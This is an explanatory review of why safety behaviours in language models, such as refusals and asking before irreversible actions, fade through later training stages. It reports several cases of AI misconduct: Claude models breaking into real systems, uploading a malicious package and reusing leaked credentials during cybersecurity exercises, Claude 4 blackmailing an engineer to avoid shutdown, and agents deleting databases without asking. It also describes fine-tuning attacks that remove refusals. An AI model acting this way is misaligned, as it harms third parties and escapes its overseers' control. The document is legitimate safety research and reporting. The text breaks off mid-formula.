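# Keeping rarely used safety behaviors intact through later stages of AI training

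## Training stages and behaviors needed only in rare situations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the network weights that the previous stage produced. At some point they also teach the model to respond safely, for example by declining to help with a weapon or asking before deleting somebody's files. Later stages change the same weights for other purposes. If those stages never include situations that call for a particular safe response, they don't reward the model for keeping it, and the response may weaken even though nobody trains against it.

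Results so far are mixed on how often this happens. Most of the experiments count ordinary refusals of harmful requests or use triggers that researchers planted, because rare behaviors are hard to measure.

### The stages and their data

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents this stage for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, much of it synthetic. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions.

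Midtraining keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual size as 100 to 500 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics, science and code, with longer documents than before. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens and added agent trajectories, which are records of a model using tools over many steps. In *Olmo 3*, the report on another fully open model family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used 100 billion tokens. They deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, which blurs the line between midtraining and later stages.

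Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family was trained this way on about 2.25 million examples. Most of them were mathematics and code, and other models had written most of the responses. Researchers contrast such data with on-policy data, which consists of responses sampled from the model being trained.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In the classic version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model generates several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the ranking. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.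 According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a checking program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The data is mostly prompts, since the model supplies the responses. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its largest model for each of five domains, none of which was safety: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. It then merged the copies' weights.

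Many recipes add a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible responses y, and the value is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose one version of a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and each complies otherwise. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is then 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Ettinger and colleagues left this penalty out, as many recent teams have. Distillation, a related tool, trains a model to match the output probabilities of another model, the teacher. The smallest K2-Horizon model was distilled from several teachers instead of going through a final round of supervised fine-tuning.

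A model may be customized after release. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the common commercial form, in which a customer uploads data to a fine-tuning service and the provider trains a private copy of the model on that data. The provider controls the procedure but not the data, which may consist only of grade-school math problems or movie reviews.

The order of the stages can vary. The largest K2-Horizon model went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to repair gaps found in testing, and production teams commonly repeat the stages several times. To see the effect of any one stage, a tester can put the same questions to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after it.

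The Olmo 3 release makes it possible to count how much of each post-training stage carries a safety label. These are the figures for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Stage | Prompts | Labeled as safety | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | 86,224 (3.8%) | 64.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | none | 68.8 after 750 steps, 83.6 after 2,300 |

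In the last row, the safety score rose even though reinforcement learning had no safety category and no KL penalty, so a stage without safety data does not necessarily do damage. However, about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and a few of those may well have involved harmful requests. The score is also a single benchmark figure that does not isolate any rare situation.

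### What makes a safety behavior rare

A rare safety behavior is a safe response that a model should give in a kind of situation it seldom encounters in training or use, called the trigger situation. Declining to answer a plainly harmful question from a user is not rare, since the Olmo 3 data alone contains tens of thousands of safety prompts. Three other behaviors fit the definition better.

One behavior needed only in rare situations is refusing a harmful instruction in a system prompt, the text that the company deploying a model places before the user's conversation to set the model's role and rules. Nearly all system prompts are harmless and the model has to learn to obey them, so refusing goes against a well-practiced response. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists susceptibility to harmful system prompts among the problems that Anthropic found in its Claude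 4 models while still training them.

Another such behavior is asking before an irreversible action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives instructions for a coding agent that may freely edit files and run tests but must check with the user before deleting branches, dropping database tables or overwriting shared work. Most steps in a coding session don't require asking. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) collects cases in which agents acted without asking, including one that deleted a company's production database during a code freeze and another that wiped a user's home directory after misreading a path.

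The remaining example is stopping when a supposed simulation turns out to be real. Developers train and test agents largely in simulated settings, so a model may almost never encounter a real system that it expected to be simulated, although several models did in the summer of 2026.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), had treated the cases mainly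 as operational failures. In it, Anthropic wrote that the behavior it most wanted to see was "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*).

Instead of stopping, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its environment a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had judged in its reasoning that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions.

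Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger hints that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. When a single line said the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

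In the original run, an internal research model stopped after it came across the name of a real company. This seems to have been luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It described its target as a real company but continued because it assumed the exercise covered that company. When a clear note from the operator prohibited access, it stopped the attack in every replay.

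Nothing in the assessment shows that any of these models once stopped reliably in such situations and later lost the behavior. Anthropic found no single root cause. On a separate test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower better, Mythos 5 improved from an average of about 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning to 4.1 at the end. A version trained with more exercises in respecting boundaries reached 2.8. Anthropic left such exercises out of the final model and now considers that a mistake. The evidence suggests that training had taught the stopping behavior too weakly, or for too narrow a set of circumstances.

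### Four conditions that look alike

Suppose an agent deletes a database without asking. An observer sees one failure, but at least four different conditions could lie behind it.

A model that lacks a safety behavior in some setting may never have learned it there. Kutasov and colleagues concluded this about Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of its harmlessness training was chat without tools, and in scenarios with tools the model seems to have fallen back on expectations about AI characters from its pretraining text. Two findings support this explanation. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning instead of declining, and adding tool definitions to the old chat exercises substantially reduced the misconduct, even when the tools were of no use for the request. *K2-Horizon* shows a similar gap for ordinary harmful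 requests. The largest model scored 0.976 on refusing them in chat, but fully refused only 58.2% of direct malicious requests when it acted as an agent. The two test sets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

A model that fails to ask may have learned to do so and since forgotten. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of something learned earlier as a result of training on something else. Alssum and colleagues describe it in two safety-trained models, which complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment and coding data. That evidence concerns ordinary refusals. A common countermeasure is replay, also called rehearsal, which mixes examples or prompts from earlier training into the later stage. These come from a stored set called the replay buffer.

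Later training can also override a behavior if its data contains the relevant situation, or something close to it, and teaches a different response. Alssum and colleagues distinguish this conflict from forgetting, which is no longer the only threat once a customer's data includes harmful examples that contradict the earlier ones. Milder conflicts are also possible. The final version of Mythos 5 was trained with rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. If applied too broadly, such a penalty could discourage necessary questions too, though Anthropic reports no evidence that it contributed to the incidents.

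Finally, the behavior may still be present in the weights but not be activated by the input, so it can fail without any change to the model. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before a permanent deletion, and the user tells it to get on with the job. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action without confirmation prompts. The note is included in later, unrelated tasks, where it can stop the model from asking a question it otherwise would have. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent that deleted a user's emails without approval. The user blamed an automatic summary of the conversation that had dropped her instruction to wait.

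A real case can fit more than one of these categories. Mythos 5 gave up its original upload route when one line of text removed the ambiguity, which suggests that the right response was present but not activated. But a model that needs the ambiguity removed has arguably never learned to handle ambiguous evidence, which is what it would usually face in a real encounter. The distinction matters because replay cannot restore a behavior the model never learned, and making it requires testing earlier checkpoints and varying the prompts.

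### Measuring refusals in both directions

Studies in this area repeatedly report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests before and after a training stage. Before the stage, it complies with 4 of the harmful requests (a 4% attack success rate) and refuses 10 of the harmless ones (a 10% over-refusal rate). Afterwards, it complies with 2 and refuses 45. The model has become more reluctant in general, but judged by attack success alone, it would seem twice as safe. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a model can get 0% attack success by refusing every request, or 0% over-refusal by complying with every request.

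Two generations of the K2 Team's models show a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and handling harmless requests well. The older model, K2-V2, scored 0.967 on jailbreak resistance and 0.637 on harmless requests, while K2-Horizon scored 0.918 and 0.800, where higher is better. Both models had an overall safety average of 0.901.

An average can hide the loss of a rare behavior. If 20 of 10,000 harmful test requests arrive through the system prompt, and a model goes from refusing all 20 to obeying all 20, its attack success rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which most teams would attribute to noise.

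Both rates also change only when the model switches between refusing and complying. The refusal margin captures smaller changes. It is the model's raw output score for refusing minus its score for complying, where raw output scores are the numbers the model assigns to possible continuations before converting them to probabilities. If refusal scores 9 and compliance scores 4, the margin is 5. If later training shrinks the margin to 1, the model will still usually refuse, and the attack success rate may barely change.

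## Why training on other data changes an unused behavior

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. If no example contains a harmful system prompt, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to one, but training can still change that response.

A language model uses the same weights to respond to algebra problems and to harmful system prompts, so training that improves its algebra can also change how it responds to those prompts. This would not happen with a lookup table, which stores a separate response for each situation, so rewriting one leaves the others unchanged.

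### The effect of one training step

Let m be the refusal margin for some harmful request and L the loss in a later training stage. Both depend on the model's weights, θ. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and ∇m does the same for the margin. Plain gradient descent takes a small step downhill on the loss:

Δθ = −η∇L

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. For a small step, the change in the margin is roughly its slope times the distance moved, summed over all the weights:

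Δm ≈ ∇m·Δθ = −η ∇m·∇L

The harmful request does not appear in L and matters only through ∇m, which is nonzero wherever a weight affects the model's response to that request. If the same weights also affect the later task, the product ∇m·∇L is usually not zero, and the margin moves up or down. A negative product strengthens refusal, which may partly explain why Olmo 3's safety score rose during reinforcement learning with no safety category.

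The dot product of the two gradients equals their lengths (norms) multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them. A positive cosine, called an opposing overlap here, means that lowering the loss also lowers the margin. Suppose the margin is 4, the step size is 0.001, and the gradient norms are 10 for the margin and 2 for the loss. With an opposing overlap of 0.02, each step lowers the margin by 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the margin reaches zero after about 10,000 steps. With an overlap of 0.1, it reaches zero after about 2,000 steps.

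These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the overlap never changes. In practice it varies from batch to batch, and some of the changes cancel. Most developers also use optimizers that rescale the step for each weight, so the rescaled step would replace η∇L in the calculation. But the example shows how a small, consistent bias adds up. Two random directions in a model with 7 billion weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, with either sign equally likely. An overlap of 0.02 is more than a thousand times larger.

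According to the formula, larger steps should also do more damage. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on a safety task and then on a question-answering task. When they raised the learning rate for the second task, the model forgot more of the first. Their safety tasks concerned toxicity and social bias, not refusals.

### Why a steady decline looks like a sudden failure

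If refusing and complying are the only two options, a model that samples its responses refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−m). With an overlap of 0.02, the example runs as follows:

| Later training steps | Refusal margin | Chance of refusing when sampled | Highest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | Refuse |
| 2,500 | 3 | 95% | Refuse |
| 5,000 | 2 | 88% | Refuse |
| 7,500 | 1 | 73% | Refuse |
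| 10,000 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 12,500 | −1 | 27% | Comply |
| 15,000 | −2 | 12% | Comply |

The margin falls at the same rate throughout, but a tester who looks only at the highest-scoring response sees no change for almost 10,000 steps and then a complete failure. Sampling reveals the decline earlier, but distinguishing 98% from 95% takes several hundred samples from each checkpoint, and a test set for a rare situation may contain only a few prompts. On a large benchmark, the prompts fail together if their margins are all similar, and the attack success rate climbs gradually if the margins vary widely.

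### Weight decay is a minor cause

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, regardless of the data, to discourage large values. Training on the later task can restore the weights that task needs, but nothing restores those that matter only for an unused behavior.

Weight decay has a small effect at ordinary fine-tuning settings. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, that factor is 0.999999, so the weights shrink by about 1% over 10,000 steps. Shrinking only the output layer by that much would reduce a margin of 4 to 3.96. Shrinkage in earlier layers can add to this, although normalization inside the network cancels much of it. Ung and colleagues used the same learning rate and coefficient for only 100 steps, so decay shrank their weights by at most 0.01%,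 yet some of their safety scores fell by more than 40 percentage points.

Weight decay could matter more in a long stage with a high learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 100,000 steps would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 63%.

### When the measured overlap is close to zero

The one-step formula predicts damage only if the gradients oppose each other. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the cosine between the gradient of a customer's task loss and the gradient of a safety loss. Because both are gradients of losses, a negative cosine here means they conflict. The cosine was +0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Given these figures, the formula predicts that training on harmless data should protect refusals very slightly.

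However, a cosine taken over all the weights can be near zero even when there is real overlap in the weights that matter for safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction that would undo safety training. The cosines over all the weights were near 0.006 even where significant correlations existed. In one part of a small model, restricting the comparison to the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most raised the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.119.

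Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the conflict explanation more directly. They gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B extra safety training until the models complied with none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. Then they fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, and attack success rose to between 60% and 86%. They repeated the experiment on the Llama models with the 100 examples that each of two existing ranking methods rated least likely to conflict with safety. Attack success still exceeded 52% every time. One ranking cut attack success from 83% to 54% in one model, but the other led to higher attack success in one model than random examples did.

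Refusals can evidently collapse without strong conflict between gradients at the start of training. Interference between gradients could still be a cause, because both rankings use gradients computed at the starting weights, which may soon be out of date. Training took only 25 steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20), but the steps were large enough to lower the Llama models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 14 to 16 points.

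Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, worked out what can happen as the gradients turn. They wrote the movement of the weights after a short training time t as

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

where g is the initial gradient of the later task and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may avoid the directions on which a safety behavior depends. The second can still point into them, because the later task's loss surface is curved. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a perfectly smooth process can look like a sudden break.

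Damage here means the KL divergence from the original model's responses to safety prompts, not the margin. In the two-option example, the loss on refusing is 0.02 at a margin of 4, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.69 at zero. The loss rises by only 0.11 over the first half of the decline and by 0.56 over the second, so the margin can fall at a constant rate while the loss appears to rise sharply only near the end.

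Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but their proof covers only early training and assumes that the curvature bends the path toward sensitive directions. Measuring that bending in language models would take too much computation, so they scored how far each finished update reached into the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning of two small models, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from ones that damaged ordinary refusals. It did not separate them reliably with low-rank adapters, which save computing resources by restricting the update to a small number of directions.

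### Later updates fall on sensitive directions

How much later training damages an old skill also depends on the curvature of that skill's loss. After training on a task, the loss for that task is close to a minimum. Moving the weights in most directions barely changes this loss, but moving them in a few directions raises it steeply. If later updates were in random directions, they would almost never move the weights much in those few.

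Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training on a new task often changes a model along the old task's sharpest directions, those in which a small change raises the old task's loss the most. They trained small classifiers on one task and then another. Nearly 10% of the second task's update, measured by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06% of the first task's directions, more than 150 times the share expected by chance. The pattern held even when the first task was recognizing images and the second was judging the sentiment of text, so similarity between the two tasks' data cannot be the whole explanation.

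At a minimum of the old loss, the slope is zero, so a first-order formula should predict very little forgetting. It predicted little, and sometimes an improvement, but the actual loss rose sharply. A second-order estimate, which includes curvature, accounted for much more of the rise. Random updates of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

The proposed cause is the structure that the first task leaves in the weights. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly in only a few directions. The signals used to compute the next task's gradient pass through these matrices, which concentrate the gradient in a small space. That space also contains the directions in which the old task's loss rises steeply. In the theory, the effect needs at least two layers, because the other layers concentrate each layer's gradient.

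The proof covers only the first training step on the new task, in networks without the nonlinear operations that real models use. None of the experiments involved a language model or a safety behavior. In Guo and colleagues' baseline language model, the single sharpest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This suggests that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions. It is still unknown whether harmless fine-tuning changes the weights along those directions as disproportionately as it did in the small classifiers. If it does, keeping later data far from any safety topic offers little protection.

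### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base models. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between each pair was much larger at the first few output tokens than at later ones. The safety-trained Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

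Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends largely on the first few words of its response. When Qi and colleagues made the base Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot," the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

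Safety training tends to change mainly the first tokens of a response. People rarely write training examples that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at the start never produces the harmful continuation that a penalty could discourage. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly change early tokens and leave later positions close to the base model. This is not inevitable, since a staged training schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 2.7 times as much as standard DPO did.

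A behavior that depends on the first few tokens of a response should be easy to change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The largest changes were at the first tokens. Because the examples directly contradicted the safety training, the result shows how quickly later training can override a refusal, but it does not measure how quickly a refusal weakens through disuse.

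Guo and colleagues found corresponding evidence for harmless data. After their 100-example fine-tuning, they made the models start their responses with a fixed refusal phrase. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They also measured refusal and compliance scores at each layer. The refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, which means the model still had a tendency to refuse but a stronger tendency to answer.

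The researchers also copied the final layer's internal state at the first output position from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. The final state almost completely determines the scores, so copying it should restore most of the margin wherever the damage was.

These experiments tested only chat refusals, which have a standard opening. An agent that should stop halfway through a task, or ask before deleting a database, has to do so after many tokens of ordinary work. If safety training mostly affects the opening of a response, such behaviors may be weak even before later training.

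### Do safety skills settle in sharper minima?

Safety behaviors might also be fragile because training leaves them at sharper minima than other skills, where the same change in the weights does more harm. Ung and colleagues tested this with three safety tasks and three question-answering tasks. Two of the safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima. The third trained graceful responses to criticism of unsafe remarks. Its minimum was not markedly sharper, and the model forgot less of it. Across tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

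The order of training strongly affected how much the model forgot. When it learned a test of social bias and then grade-school science questions, it lost 43 points on the bias test. In the reverse order, it lost 1 point on science. The model also lost more on the bias test when that test was paired with common-sense questions, though the gaps were smaller. With one set of questions, it lost 47 points on the bias test when it learned that first, and 17 on the questions when it learned them first. With another set, the losses were 14 and 7. With only six tasks in total, the results at most suggest a link between sharpness and forgetting.

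Guo and colleagues' results for refusals seem to show the opposite. Extra safety training reduced the measured curvature about 100-fold across most of the network. After training on 100 harmless examples, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that this increase disrupts the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

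Ung and colleagues compared safety tasks with other tasks, while Guo and colleagues compared refusals before and after safety training. The sharper curvature could also be partly a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients of the refusal's probability, which shrink when a model already refuses with near certainty. Successful safety training would therefore flatten this measure, and a loss of refusals would sharpen it again.

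Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models with a method that favors flat regions of the loss landscape. Attack success after 100 examples fell from 59.6% to 42.1% in a Llama model and from 67.5% to 24.5% in a Qwen model. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 49.4% and 34.2%. Sharpness probably contributes to the weakening of refusals, but reducing it did not come close to preventing it.

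### Accumulated experience and memory

The explanations so far concern how the weights move. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask how much earlier experience it takes to withstand later pressure. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule, and keeps a tally of which choice its environment has rewarded in each situation. Suppose it has met a situation N times when obeying was rewarded, and then n times when breaking the rule was rewarded. In the simplest version, its probability of breaking the rule is

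(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

After 100 exposures that reward obedience, the probability is about 1%. It then takes 100 opposing exposures to bring it to 50%. The number of opposing exposures needed for a full reversal therefore grows in direct proportion to the number of earlier exposures.

The first violation comes much sooner, after a number of opposing exposures that grows only with the square root of N. For N = 100, at least one violation becomes more likely than not after 12 exposures, when the chance of a violation on any single decision is still about 11%. For N = 1,000, this takes 37 exposures. The first violation comes even sooner when many copies of the agent are running. With enough earlier experience, 100 copies reach it after about a tenth as many exposures as a single copy.

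A learner that forgets loses most of this protection. If each new exposure moves the probability a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, seven opposing exposures are enough to reverse the behavior, no matter how long the earlier training lasted.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict which choice the environment would reward. The networks first met each of 144 situations about 139 times in an environment that reflected human judgments, and then entered one that always rewarded completing the task. Some trained only on the newest observation. Others used full replay, drawing each batch from their entire history, with the same number of training steps. The violation rates below are for situations where the first environment never rewarded breaking the rule:

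| Training method | Opposing exposures per situation | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 21 | 0.12 |
| No replay | 3.5 | Above 0.97 |

The network with full replay stayed close to the tally's prediction of 0.13, and those without it behaved like the forgetful learner. Replay also preserves unwanted behavior. When the order of the environments was reversed, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of the human environment. A network without replay fell below that rate within about 30 rounds.

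These networks take two numbers as input and return one probability; they are not language models. The later environment also rewards the forbidden choice in the very situations where the rule applies, so the experiment tests what happens when later training opposes a rule, not when it leaves the rule unused. In the tally model, the entry for a situation that never comes up again stays the same, as it would in a lookup table. Brennan and colleagues propose a follow-up with an open-weight language model that would vary the amount of earlier training and the use of replay, but the later stage would again reward breaking the rule.

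## What later training has erased and what it has left intact

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens ordinary refusals. Caution in agents has held up better, at least on one benchmark. The closest tests of whether rarely used behaviors last come from behaviors that researchers tie to a planted trigger, and the results are mixed. Some of these behaviors faded during a single later stage of training, while others survived every attempt to remove them.

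### Early evidence on refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurement of how later fine-tuning weakens safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on public datasets of the kind a customer might use, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5 before and after one pass through each dataset.

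| Later data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not always do so.

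Data that opposed the safety training did far more harm. Training on ten harmful requests with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing harmful but trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to open its answers by agreeing. They raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Later data can evidently contradict a safety behavior without mentioning any dangerous subject.

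Besides the order of training, the format of the later task seems to have mattered in experiments by Ung and colleagues, which tested social bias and toxicity instead of refusals. On the toxicity test, where the model labels statements as toxic or not toxic, it lost 4 points after training on five-option common-sense questions and 38 points after training on yes-or-no ones. On the multiple-choice bias test, it lost more after the five-option questions. In both cases, the loss was larger when the later questions had a format similar to the test's. On the third safety task, which required free-form replies, unlike any of the later questions, the model lost at most 4.4 points. That comparison is only suggestive, because a classifier scored those replies while the other tests had fixed answers.

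### The same three tasks in six orders

Developers and customers often fine-tune a model more than once. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how damage to safety develops over a sequence of harmless tasks. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to write code, summarize German text and answer science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. For each task they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

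After every task, the researchers gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The requests were plain chat messages, so the results are about ordinary refusals.

Attack success ended higher than it began in all twelve sequences. The average rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral, which complied with about half the requests even before fine-tuning, and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama. Every sequence used the same 15,000 examples, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on their order:

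| Order of tasks (Llama 3 8B) | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
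| Science, code, summaries | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Each task's effect on safety depended on its place in the training order. Code raised Llama's attack success by about 25 points when it came first, but lowered it by 3 and 14 points in the two sequences where it came last. Science questions added 5 points at the start and 13 or 22 at the end. A developer who tested each dataset separately on the original model would have picked science as the safest of the three, yet it was the final task in the two worst sequences. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the final attack success rates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral.

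Llama also became more willing to answer in general. OR-Bench contains a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and the original model refused 72.4% of them. After the three tasks, it refused 12.3% on average.

Over-refusal on this set varied little across the first three training orders in the table (standard deviation 1.8 points), while attack success varied widely (standard deviation 16.8). So the drop in attack success after a final round of code training may not mean that refusals had returned. The classifier counts only harmful responses, and a model just trained on code might answer a harmful request without refusing it and still produce nothing harmful. Reading the responses would show whether the model had refused.

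Three rounds of training on code alone, with a third as much data in total, still raised attack success by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so the variety of tasks was not essential. The choice of model made a larger difference. Attack success on Gemma 2 9B rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% across the six task orders, and never exceeded 15.4%. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed safety examples into each task and kept the model's outputs close to the original ones, attack success on Mistral and Llama ended below its starting level in every order.

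### Caution that survived in agents

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected a similar loss in agents but did not find one. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses tools that a language model simulates. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

Most of the benchmark's requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug without giving the new dose. The agent doesn't need to refuse outright, but a safe agent checks the records or asks. This behavior resembles asking before an irreversible action much more than a chat refusal does. But almost all of the benchmark's tasks are risky, so the behavior isn't rare within it.

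The four open models in the study had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had already been through their developers' safety training. Even so, one of the two scoring models rated their safety at only about 1.4 to 1.7, and they typically acted at the first opportunity. Because they had little caution to lose, Plaut first trained them to be more cautious, using DPO on pairs of safer and less safe attempts. A second round of DPO then favored more helpful attempts.

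To measure what was left, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

Persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

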